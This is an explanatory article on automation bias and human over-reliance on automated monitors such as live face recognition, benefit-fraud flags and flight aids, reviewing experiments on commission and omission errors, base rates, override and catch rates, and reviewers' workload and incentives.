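# Over-reliance on automated surveillance and safety systems, and what it does to human oversight

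## What does it mean to rely too much on an automated monitor?

Over-reliance on an automated monitor means accepting its output, or the absence of an alert, when a reasonable check would have shown that the monitor was wrong. An automated monitor is a system that watches people, places or records and produces an alert, a match or a score for staff to act on. Police forces use such systems to pick wanted people out of a crowd, and benefit and tax offices use them to find claims and returns that look irregular. The usual safeguard is a reviewer, an employee whose job is to check an output before anyone acts on it.

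In an ordinary failure, a benefit office's matching program might flag a claimant for undeclared wages. The officer on duty, who has thirty other cases to close, accepts the flag and sends a demand for repayment. Nobody opens the claimant's file, which contains a letter from the employer showing that the wages went to another woman with the same name.

### The errors and their names

Kathleen Mosier and fellow researchers studied pilots in simulated flights in the 1990s and named this behaviour automation bias, the tendency to use a system's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of evidence. Skitka describes the two errors that follow from it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as the benefit officer did. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The officer would have made this error by leaving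 a file closed because the program had failed to flag a claimant's undeclared wages. Omission errors are harder to find afterwards, since there is often no decision on record to question.

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) count neither error as automation bias unless the person had access to evidence against the system. If the employer's letter had never reached the file, the officer would have made the same mistake without over-relying on the system. The three authors distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which the person never consults the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the person sees it and follows the system anyway. To illustrate the strong form, they recount a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist directed pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Three quarters of the pilots did so, even though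 the cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made that error.

The weak form is close to complacency, which is reduced checking of a system because it has usually been right. Researchers do not agree on how to define or measure complacency, and some dislike the word. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) object that "complacency" is a judgmental term for the operator's behavior and that "over-reliance" can be misleading about causes. In their study of breast screening, computer prompts made some readers perform worse on some cases, even among those who said they mistrusted the tool. False prompts, for instance, leave the reader less time and attention for the rest of the image. This objection is a good reason to define over-reliance by what a person accepted and what a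 check would have shown, without assuming anything about the person's state of mind.

### Sound reliance on a good tool

Following an automated system is often right. In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students performed simulated flight tasks that included 100 events needing a response. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid stayed silent on six events and gave wrong directions on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges were always accurate.

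The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events on which the aid was silent, while the unaided students missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong directions. Yet they scored better over all 100 events, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. Compared with the unaided group, they gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and about six fewer on the twelve where it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would stop helping once it was wrong on roughly one event in five.

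*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found a similar pattern in an experiment on drug prescribing. Compared with no computer support, correct support cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. The same person can therefore rely on a tool appropriately in some cases and too much in others, and an average score hides the over-reliance. People can also rely too much on a tool whose reliability they underestimate. The students in Skitka's study put their aid's reliability at about 82%, when it was 94% both for notifying them of events and for giving correct directions, yet they still followed most of its wrong directions.

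### Two ways in which a check disappears

Sometimes the reviewer stops checking the system's output, often because it has been right so many times before. The reviewer still approves each case when prompted, and the log records a human decision. In other cases the organisation removes the check to save time or money. It may send letters without anyone reviewing the system's flags, or keep the reviewers but give them more files than anyone could read.

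That last arrangement results from a lack of time, though it is easy to mistake for inattention. Suppose a proper check takes fifteen minutes. Two officers working seven hours each can then check 56 flags a day between them. If 400 flags arrive and all of them must go out by evening, each flag gets about two minutes, however diligent the officers are. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes how review becomes nominal once the volume of material persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle, and proposes limiting the inflow.

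Jovchevski and colleagues would not call a failure to verify a system's output automation bias when the workload is unreasonable. Their example is Lavender, a system the Israel Defense Forces used to produce lists of potential targets during the Gaza war. Evidence suggests that analysts frequently approved its targets with minimal scrutiny, sometimes in a few seconds. Some writers have called that automation bias, but Jovchevski and colleagues consider it wrongful use of the system or malicious misuse, to the extent that the analysts had no time to verify the targets.

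People affected by a decision may not be able to tell whether the officer had time to check the machine's output and didn't, or never had the time. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, reasons in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a process becomes in effect automated when the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. It borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. But the right remedy depends on why the officer didn't check. Training might help an officer who has time to open the file and doesn't, but it won't help one who has only two minutes. An agency that responds to every failure with a training course may be blaming its officers for the effects of its own staffing decision.

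### False alerts, missed cases and base rates

How many errors there are for a reviewer to catch depends on a few numbers that are easy to misread. In live face recognition, for example, software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and gives each comparison a similarity score. Staff set a threshold, and the system disregards scores below it. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) gives 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the threshold in some police systems. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts, which point to the wrong person, but increases missed cases, in which a wanted person's score is too low to trigger an alert. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect.

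In a hypothetical crowd of 100,000 people, 10 are wanted. The system detects 90% of the wanted people and falsely flags 0.1% of the others.

- Wanted people: 10 × 0.9 = 9 true alerts, and 1 missed case.
- Everyone else: 99,990 × 0.001 = about 100 false alerts.

An officer who receives one of these 109 alerts has about an 8% chance of looking at a wanted person, even though the system raises no alert for 99.9% of the other passers-by. The chance is so low because the base rate, the share of wanted people in the crowd, is only one in ten thousand. If 1,000 of the 100,000 were wanted, the same system would give 900 true alerts and 99 false ones, so about 90% of its alerts would be right. A stricter threshold also changes the balance. If the system detected only 7 of the original 10 wanted people but cut false flags to 0.01%, it would give 7 true alerts and about 10 false ones, and miss 3 wanted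 people.

Recent police figures are far better than the invented ones. POST reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live system in 2024–25 were true, and puts the false positive rate at 0.0003%. That rate is a share of all the faces scanned, which the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* puts at more than three million. The ten false alerts were about 0.5% of all alerts. Both measures are legitimate, but the officer in the street needs the second, which can change sharply. The South East Londoner, a local news site, puts the force's rate of false alerts at 87.5% in 2020 and 0.56% in 2025.

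A deployment can also have a low false match rate per face and lead to no arrests. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that the British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces and got one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. That false match rate is slightly lower than the Metropolitan Police's.

Missed cases are harder to count than false alerts. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists each deployment of its live facial recognition (LFR) cameras. In Ilford on 6 January 2026, with a threshold of 0.64 and a watchlist of 16,843 people, the system scanned an estimated 18,285 faces and gave 12 alerts. All 12 were true, and 7 led to arrests. The record has columns for false alerts but not for wanted people who passed without an alert, and nobody at the scene could know how many there were.

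In the invented crowd, about eleven in twelve alerts are wrong, so an officer soon learns to doubt them. At the Metropolitan Police's rate, about one alert in two hundred is wrong, so an officer may work for weeks before seeing an error.

### Why an override rate cannot show it

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers depart from, is often the one figure an agency has for judging whether its reviewers are checking, but it is very weak evidence. Suppose a system gives 1,000 yes-or-no outputs and 50 are wrong. Reviewer A overrides 40 of the wrong ones, and Reviewer B overrides 40 of the right ones. Both have an override rate of 4%, but the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer detects and corrects, is 80% for A and zero for B.

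| | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Override rate | Catch rate | Decisions still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 50 |
| Reviewer A | 40 | 0 | 4% | 80% | 10 |
| Reviewer B | 0 | 40 | 4% | 0% | 90 |
| Rejects everything | 50 | 950 | 100% | 100% | 950 |

Reviewer B leaves the public worse off than no reviewer would. The last row shows that a catch rate can mislead too, if nobody also counts the correct outputs that the reviewer rejected. France's data protection authority, CNIL (2024), treats blind acceptance and rejection on principle as opposite failures, either of which can make results worse. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) go further in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*. They advise that operators should have no power to interfere with the outputs of a system that performs substantially better than people, which presupposes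 that someone has measured how well the system and people each perform.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the reviewer's work as signal detection. Like a surveillance camera, the reviewer has to detect a faint signal, in this case a sign that the output is wrong, and can miss it or see it where it is absent. Because the reviewer can make both kinds of error, one number cannot describe their performance.

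A low override rate may mean that the system is accurate or that staff approve files without reading them. A high rate may mean that staff are alert, that they override too readily, or that the system is bad. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and asks for reviews of individual cases alongside the figures. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists error detection rate and override frequency as separate measures. It adds that a system which needs frequent human correction should not be used until its makers have fixed it.

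### How researchers measure over-reliance

Calculating a catch rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong, so experimenters plant the errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, 12 of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among the most experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These percentages do not carry over to a working clinic, because the study did not use a real product and the error rate was high, with 12 errors in the last 40 images. Planting errors can also be used outside experiments. The EDPS's checklist recommends adding simulated anomalies to reviewers' work where this harms nobody, and auditing a sample of past decisions,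 such as 10%. To find omission errors, the sample has to include cases that the system did not flag.

A finer method asks people for their own answer before they see the system's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only where the first answer was right, the advice was wrong and the person switched. This isolates the harm the advice did, but it leaves out every case in which the person and the system made the same mistake independently, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the system. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that researchers disagree about those cases. About ten of the experiments followed an older convention, which also counts a shared mistake as over-reliance if the person keeps it. Two studies can therefore report different rates for identical behaviour. Raees and Papangelis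 also found that plain agreement rates and switching rates, which many of the experiments reported, share the override rate's defect of ignoring whether the advice was right.

Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay participants, and 20 had participants answer before they saw the advice. A police officer whose phone shows a match has no earlier answer of their own to compare it with.

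## Why do people stop checking a system that is usually right?

A reviewer who stops checking a reliable system usually faces no consequences. If 2% of a program's flags are wrong, a reviewer who approves 50 of them unread has about a 36% chance of approving no wrong ones. When a wrong flag goes through, the reviewer may never hear about it, because the complaint goes to another office or the person affected gives up. Reading the files takes time every day, and the flag turns out to be right in nearly every case.

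### The task that automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation leaves people with a task they do badly. Bainbridge wrote about process plants and aircraft cockpits, where designers automated whatever they could because they considered operators unreliable. Operators kept the jobs that designers did not know how to automate, chiefly watching for faults and taking over when one occurred. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. Bainbridge also saw two problems with watching, although it seems simpler.

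One reason is limited attention. Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators will not watch it closely if it has worked well for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

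Checking a computer's decisions also takes knowledge that the person may not have, and Bainbridge called the job "an impossible task". A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster than a person, using more information. The person checking it cannot follow its steps as they happen, and can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the person has no sound basis for deciding what is acceptable.

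The half-hour limit applies less directly to a benefit office, where flags arrive as separate cases, each with a file to read, than the knowledge problem does. An officer can compare a flagged name with the name on an employer's letter, but if the output is a risk score, which predicts how likely a person is to offend, be harmed or owe money, the file may contain nothing to compare it with. Strauch's (2017) review, *Ironies of Automation*, which borrows Bainbridge's title, concluded that the problems were still unresolved three and a half decades after the original paper, despite all the research it had inspired.

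### Response rates with and without an aid

In an experiment published in 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured how much vigilance people lose when they have an automated aid. Each of 80 students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with a symbol for their aircraft, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. If a student did nothing, the gauge went back to normal after ten seconds, so a missed event left no trace on the screen.

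The researchers counted an event as missed only if the student did not respond at all. Pressing the wrong button still showed that the student had noticed something. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, compared with 3% for students without it. This difference is the best evidence in the experiment, because both groups faced the same six events with the same gauges. Aided students also followed 65% of the aid's wrong directions, but the other group had no directions to follow, so there is no comparison for that figure. Nine of the 39 students whose results Skitka analysed followed all six wrong directions, and one followed none.

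Students with the aid rated the task as difficult as those without it did, reported as much effort and tracked the target no better. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. Because they answered the questionnaire after the flights, some may have been describing what they had just done.

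The students flew for little more than an hour in the whole session, and the aid failed on 12 events in 100, so they had neither long experience with the aid nor evidence that it was near-perfect. Professional pilots behaved similarly in a more realistic simulator. According to the trade publication Aviation Today, the researchers reminded pilots before a simulated flight that they could check for an engine fire on five other indicators. The warning system then gave a false fire message, and nearly all of the pilots shut down an engine. Afterwards, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

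Aviation Today reports that Skitka's explanations are partly social. People take the route that needs the least thought, and they work less hard in a group than alone. They may treat the computer as another member of the group, or as an authority that knows better. In a follow-up experiment, two-person crews made as many errors as individuals.

### Where the attention goes

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey offered a more general explanation in a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks gives less attention to the one a reliable system already handles, and more to the rest. In the flight experiment, for example, the aid monitored the gauges but didn't help with the joystick.

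Moving attention this way is often sensible. But each time nothing goes wrong, the person has a little more reason to check less often, and a rare failure may come too late to break the habit. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that people become complacent when several tasks compete for their attention, that this affects experts as well as novices, and that practice alone does not prevent it. Their account also explains why reminding conscientious staff to be careful can fail, since they never decided to be careless.

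Attention can also lapse while the person is looking at the right thing. Experiments on commission errors suggest that some people do not look at the contrary information, some look and discount it, and others look without taking it in. A log of whether a benefit officer opened the claimant's file would reveal only the first of these failures.

On this account, workload matters even when an officer has enough time for each case. An officer who reviews flags between telephone calls has to answer the calls immediately, while the flags seem safe to leave to the system. Checking also adds work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which computer support made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too.

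### What a check costs, and who pays

The reviewer does the work of checking, while most of the benefit goes to somebody else. Suppose a check takes 10 minutes, 2% of flags are wrong, and checks catch half of the wrong ones. Each check then has a 1% chance of finding an error (0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01).

- If an uncorrected error costs the reviewer 60 minutes of paperwork, a check saves the reviewer 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 minutes on average.
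- If the error puts the flagged person in jail for three days, or 4,320 minutes, a check saves that person 0.01 × 4,320 = about 43 minutes on average.

A reviewer who considers only their own time would skip the check, because it takes 10 minutes and saves them 36 seconds. If the flagged person's time is counted too, the check saves more than four times as much time as it takes. The reviewer alone would break even only if a third of all flags were wrong, but with the flagged person's time included, checking is worthwhile once about one flag in 200 is wrong. Between those two error rates, a reviewer can act rationally and still check far too little. Few officials are this selfish, but an office that counts closed cases and not wrongful detentions pushes its staff in that direction.

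Blame can add to the imbalance. A reviewer who follows a wrong output can blame the system and the managers who bought it, but one who overrides a correct output has nobody else to blame. Suppose a reviewer thinks an output is 60% likely to be wrong, and expects three times as much blame for a mistaken override as for a mistaken approval. The expected blame is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for approving and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for overriding. To minimize blame, the reviewer would approve an output they believe is probably wrong, and would override it only if they were more than 75% sure of the error.

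The three-to-one ratio is invented, and there is little direct evidence on how blame falls in practice. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) argues more generally that productivity targets and approval from superiors can make it rational for public officials to rely on a system, especially when they expect the drawbacks of questioning it to outweigh the benefits. Blame could also encourage checking. After a wrongful arrest has been in the news, officers may worry more about following the next bad match, and in some experiments people checked more when they had to answer for their accuracy.

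### Numbers and fluent explanations

The form of an output can also discourage checking. A number looks exact and gives the reviewer a starting point, and people tend to stay close to a starting point even when they have reason to move away from it. Psychologists call this anchoring. One common way to measure it compares a person's first estimate, the advice and the person's final estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

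Someone who first estimates 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI estimate. In a statistical model of their final answers, the AI's estimate had almost as much influence as the expert's own earlier one. Rosbach and colleagues point out that it is generally rational to give independent, well-intentioned advice a weight of about a half, and that people usually give it about 0.3. The experts did better overall with the AI, but their answers also moved towards its estimate when it was wrong, and they abandoned a correct estimate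 for a faulty one at a rate of about 7%. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less.

Well-written prose can have a similar effect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations from a large language model, a program that generates text. Participants relied on the AI's predictions more when an explanation came with them, and much of the increase came from cases in which the prediction was wrong. Their overall accuracy hardly changed. This comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating. Participants who saw the most persuasive explanations also took much longer to respond, which suggests that they were not skipping the material. They may have spent the extra time reading arguments for wrong answers.

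People will also follow a recommendation that comes without an explanation. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants chose between job applicants. They showed little bias without suggestions, but when a simulated AI made severely biased recommendations, they followed them around 90% of the time.

### Errors that a diligent reviewer misses

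A large experiment suggests that many reviewers do check a system's output, but miss errors because they lack the knowledge to recognise them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with a value "according to the AI", and decided whether the value was correct. The researchers had written these values themselves and knew which ones were wrong.

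The researchers varied three conditions at random. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion, and a separately chosen half could win a 75 pence bonus by finishing among the most accurate tenth. The researchers then scored everyone on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

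People rejected fewer values when they had to type a correction, as we would expect from the argument about the effort of checking. They accepted more of the wrong values but also rejected fewer of the right ones. The extra work did not reduce overall accuracy, which was 68% with it and 66% without it. That difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the participants' characteristics and the time they spent.

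The bonus had no meaningful effect, and neither did the accuracy of the first three suggestions. If people quickly learned to trust or distrust a system, those who began with three wrong values should have been more careful afterwards. But three tables give people little experience with a system, while an officer may use the same program for years. Spatola reports experiments in which people came to rely on systems that gave direct answers, and were then less able to detect even obvious errors.

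Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier. The sceptics among them caught more of the wrong values and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct values. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so people who distrust AI may differ in other ways that make them better checkers.

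The catch rate depended heavily on the kind of error. Participants caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for reporting emissions, even though those rules were on the screen. They spent about as long on wrong values (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds), and Beck and colleagues think that most were already making a considerable effort. An agency would catch more errors of this kind by teaching its staff the rules than by telling them to concentrate.

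### Mixed findings on time pressure

In most experiments, people rely more on an automated aid when they are in a hurry. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a new measure of reliance on AI, describes the evidence for this as robust. The findings are less consistent on whether hurried people also over-rely, meaning that they follow the aid when it is wrong.

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an automated aid. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more. This improved their results when the aid was highly reliable, because participants with more time rejected good advice, but it made their results worse when the aid was unreliable.

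In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both photographs were of the same person. Participants answered, saw a simulated face recognition system's answer, and then answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. Its help improved their accuracy most when they had only 2 seconds, but its wrong answers lowered their accuracy at all three time limits. The pattern was the same in an earlier version of the experiment but was not statistically significant, possibly because the faces were too easy to match.

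In that experiment, the photographs disappeared before the system's answer appeared, so participants could not look again. The experiment therefore measured how readily people give up their own answer, rather than whether they skip a check. The system also gave two wrong answers at each speed, which is very few for measuring how people respond to errors.

The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment made half of their estimates under time pressure. They relied on the AI more when time was short. They did not abandon correct estimates more often, but when they did, their answers were further from the truth. Rosbach and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people relied on automation less under time pressure. The effect seems to depend on the task, and perhaps on whether following the aid is quicker than deciding alone. An agency that gives its reviewers more time should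 therefore expect them to rely less on the system, but this will help only if they use the time to find its errors.

### When a more accurate system lets more errors through

If people check a system less as it improves, the improvement can be smaller than it looks or even disappear. For example, an agency with 1,000 cases might replace an older system with a more accurate one, and its reviewers might then check less.

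| | Wrong outputs | Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 (10%) | 80% | 80 | 20 (2%) |
| Newer system | 40 (4%) | 30% | 12 | 28 (2.8%) |

The newer system makes 60 fewer errors, but its errors harm eight more people. The agency would do better than before only if its reviewers caught more than half of the newer system's errors. A more accurate system can harm more people only within a certain range of error rates. If the newer system were wrong in fewer than 2% of cases, fewer errors would get through than with the older system even if nobody checked.

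No experiment described here shows a catch rate falling from 80% to 30% because a system improved, and the real fall may be much smaller. But a catch rate can also fall without any loss of attention, if the improvement removes the errors that were easy to see. Suppose a system makes 100 errors, half of them swapped digits and half misapplied rules, and reviewers catch each kind as often as Beck and colleagues' participants did. They catch about 57. If an upgrade then removes all the swapped digits, the same reviewers, working just as hard, catch about 16 of the remaining 50, and their catch rate falls from 57% to 31%. Fewer errors get through, about 35 instead of 43, but nearly all of them are errors the staff do not know how to recognise.

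## Can a human reviewer correct a face recognition system?

The reviewer of a face recognition search compares photographs of strangers, and decades of experiments have shown that people do this surprisingly badly, even with good photographs. The task seems to need no training because people recognise friends and relatives at a glance, but that skill depends on knowing the person.

### From a probe image to a candidate list

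Retrospective face recognition starts with a probe image, such as a still of an unknown robber from a shop's camera. The software finds the face and converts it into a vector, a list of typically 128 to 512 numbers. It does the same for every photograph in a database, which may hold mugshots, driving licence photographs or pictures from social media. It then measures how close the probe's vector is to each of the others. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, a and b:

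similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line corrects for the lengths of the vectors. The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) describes a research system that treats two face images as the same person if their score is 0.40 or above.

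A police search usually produces a ranked list of the faces in the database most similar to the image being searched (the probe). The list might contain eight faces, and sometimes contains hundreds. Many systems also show each candidate's similarity score and biographical details such as previous convictions. The reviewer compares the probe with each candidate and decides which of them, if any, is the same person. Software set to display the eight nearest faces will do so even if the person in the probe is not in the database.

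At a passport gate or after a live face recognition alert, the reviewer compares one pair of faces, already knowing whether the software matched them. Most experiments on reviewers use this simpler task.

### Passport officers and their lists

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on lists of possible matches like those Australian passport staff use to detect fraud. For each applicant, the software searched more than a million passport photographs for the eight most similar faces. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant or decide that none of the faces matched.

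The 48 untrained participants were right on 47.6% of the lists, and 24 passport officers who used the software in their daily work were right on 48.1%. Answering "absent" every time would have scored 50%. Seven specialist facial examiners, who spend much of their working day on detailed comparisons, scored 69.1%. They picked a wrong face less often than the others, but were just as likely to overlook the right one.

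Practice alone did not seem to help. The officers checked an average of 60 lists a day, yet their accuracy was unrelated to their years of service, and individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. The two photographs of an adult applicant were taken nearly ten years apart on average, which made the task harder, but all the photographs met passport standards, unlike most stills from a shop's camera.

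Reviewers' mistakes limit what good software can achieve. In a benchmark test at the time, this software placed the right face among its top eight in about 90% of searches of 1.6 million mugshots. Carragher and Hancock report that when White and colleagues gave similar lists to students, the students found only 44% of the adult applicants whose photographs were in the lists. If both figures applied to the same searches, the software and a student together would find about 40% of the people searched for (0.9 × 0.44).

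### Why better software can make the list harder

Participants also did badly on lists that did not include the applicant, where an old photograph of the applicant could not have caused the errors. White and colleagues suggest that the size of the database caused them. Suppose one person in 100,000 looks enough like the person being searched for to fool a reviewer. A database of 10,000 people probably contains no lookalike, but a database of a million contains about ten.

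The quality of the algorithm matters for the same reason. A poor algorithm would mix those ten lookalikes with faces that a reviewer could dismiss immediately. A better one would rank the lookalikes at the top and might fill all eight places with them. It would still help the police when the robber is in the database, because it would be more likely to list him. When he is not, the reviewer might have to reject eight convincing strangers.

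The passport lists may show this effect. People usually find faces of another ethnicity harder to match, but here participants were right more often for non-white applicants (52.3%) than for white ones (48.1%). About three quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had many more white faces to choose lookalikes from. White and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, since they had not designed the study to test it. Carragher and Hancock also cite a 2018 experiment in which both novices and professional reviewers made more errors as the number of candidates grew.

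### Scores and biographies assigned at random

In White and colleagues' experiments, the candidates appeared in random order, so participants could not tell which face the software had ranked first. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested how reviewers judge candidates when they see more than the faces. They asked 149 American adults recruited online to act as examiners in two searches, each with a surveillance image from a real investigation and three candidates. The researchers found the candidates online by looking for similar-looking but presumably innocent people, so the right answer was always "none of them".

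Stewart and Kukucka randomly assigned each candidate in one search a confidence score of 98, 90 or 84, supposedly from the software, and each candidate in the other a short biography.

| Detail attached to the candidate | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
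| In prison at the time of the crime | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the military | 3.14 | 22.6% |

Participants thought a face looked more like the perpetrator's when it had a high score, but they were not more likely to choose it, contrary to the researchers' prediction. A criminal record did affect their choices, and the man with similar convictions received about half of all identifications. However, the overall effect of the biographies on similarity ratings fell just short of statistical significance.

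The experiment is stronger evidence that people are willing to pick somebody than that they have automation bias. In the search with scores, 74% of participants identified an innocent man, and 57% did in the search with biographies. Nobody did the first search without scores, so we cannot tell whether the scores made people more willing to choose.

There are other reasons for caution. The search with scores used only white faces and the search with biographies used only Black faces, so the difference between the two searches may come more from the faces than from the kind of information. Participants also remembered the details poorly. Only 21 made fewer than two mistakes when judging six statements about what they had seen. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some noticed that a candidate had been in prison without realizing that this gave him an alibi.

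### Seeing the verdict first

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 12 difficult pairs of faces to 376 volunteers in Maryland and analysed the answers of 343. Of these, 120 saw only the faces. The others also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people"; 103 believed the labels came from a computer, and 120 believed they came from a person. The researchers had labelled each pair "same" for half of these volunteers and "different" for the other half, so the labels were right half of the time.

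When two photographs showed different people, volunteers wrongly judged them to be the same person 25% of the time under a "same" label and 17% of the time under a "different" label. When the photographs did show the same person, the figures were 72% and 66%. Howard and colleagues used these rates to separate two things that a label might change:

- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

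H is the share of same-person pairs that people call "same", F is the share of different-person pairs that they call "same", and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well people tell same-person pairs from different-person pairs. The criterion (c) measures how similar two faces must look before people answer "same". With a "same" label, H is 0.72 and F is 0.25, so z(H) is about 0.58 and z(F) about −0.67, which gives a d′ of about 1.25 and a c of about 0.05. With a "different" label, d′ is about 1.37 and c about 0.27.

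The difference in sensitivity was small enough to be due to chance, but the difference in criterion was not. Earlier researchers had proposed that labels draw attention away from the faces, much as an automated aid can draw attention away from a gauge, but that should have lowered sensitivity. Howard and colleagues' volunteers apparently looked as carefully as before but accepted less resemblance as a match when they had read "same person", so telling such reviewers to look harder might not help.

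The labels had almost the same effect whether volunteers thought they came from a computer or a person, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement. This suggests that a second officer who knows a colleague's verdict may be no more independent than one who knows the software's. The effect also seems to grow when the faces are harder to compare. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which people moved further towards the algorithm's answer when the faces were masked.

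### Better than alone, worse than the system

Random labels cannot show whether a person and an accurate system do better together. Carragher and Hancock tested this in five online experiments in Britain. Participants judged 84 pairs of faces alone, then another 84 with a system's verdict on the screen. The verdicts were based on a real system that had classified every pair correctly, so the researchers added errors. In most of the experiments, they reversed the verdict on the pairs that were hardest for the system.

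| Accuracy of the system | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 97.6%, with similarity scores | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 90.5%, wrong only on pairs that people find easy | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |

People did better with help from each accurate system, but on average they were never as accurate as the system itself. They did not blindly follow the inaccurate system, even in a further experiment in which nobody told them how accurate it was.

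Participants made most of their mistakes by relying on the system too little. The 97.6% accurate system was wrong on two of the 84 pairs, while participants using it were wrong on about 14. Even if they accepted both of its errors, they must have made about 12 mistakes by overruling it when it was right.

People also over-relied on the system. When it wrongly labeled two strangers as the same person, people's accuracy on those pairs was about 15 percentage points lower than without a verdict, though this figure comes from only two pairs. In the experiment where the system's errors were easy to spot, the researchers expected people to correct them, because about nine in ten or more had judged those pairs correctly without help. Accuracy still fell when the screen showed the wrong verdict.

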